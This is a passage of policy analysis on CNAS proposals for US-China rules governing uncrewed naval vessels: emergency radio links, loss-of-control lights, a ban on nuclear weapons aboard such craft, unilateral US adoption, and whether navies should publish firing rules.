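Hotlines would help governments exchange explanations after an incident, but they are far too slow to stop an automatic response. They also work only if someone answers, and CNAS found that China tended to treat military communication links as a reward for good American behaviour, so the links were least available when relations were worst. In the first minutes, a radio frequency on which any ship could reach an uncrewed vessel's operator would be more useful. The operator could explain, for example, that the vessel had a steering fault, and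 the warship's crew could ask for proof, such as an immediate stop.

CNAS recommends that uncrewed vessels have a way to signal loss of control. Ships already show two red lights, one above the other, when they can't manoeuvre as the collision rules require. An uncrewed boat could switch on the same lights automatically when its radio link fails, and broadcast a warning with its position. This would have been valuable for the Ukrainian boat that drifted towards Romania. In a contested strait, an enemy could see from the lights which boat to capture, so navies would probably use them only in peacetime.

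CNAS would also let either side suspend most of the measures at any time. That makes an agreement easier to sign but gives little assurance in a crisis, when a government may want to use uncrewed vessels because losing one seems less serious. The one measure neither side could suspend is a proposed ban on carrying nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed craft. The ban would remove one of the worst possible consequences of a seizure or misfire, but outsiders would find it very hard to verify.

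The United States could adopt many of these rules without waiting for China. Experts who played a CNAS and Hoover game about a South China Sea crisis in about 2030 recommended doing so even if China refused to sign or broke its promises. Shugart told Breaking Defense that the United States would probably program its vessels that way anyway, so it would give up little. Even if only one side's boats behave predictably, an encounter has fewer ways to go wrong.

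That reasoning is strongest for steering, lights and radio procedures. But if a navy publicly promised when a vessel would hold fire, an opponent could use that promise to plan how to seize the vessel without being fired on. A navy could publish how its boats will manoeuvre and signal while keeping their firing rules secret. Publishing the firing rules would add little reassurance, since the other side could not check them.
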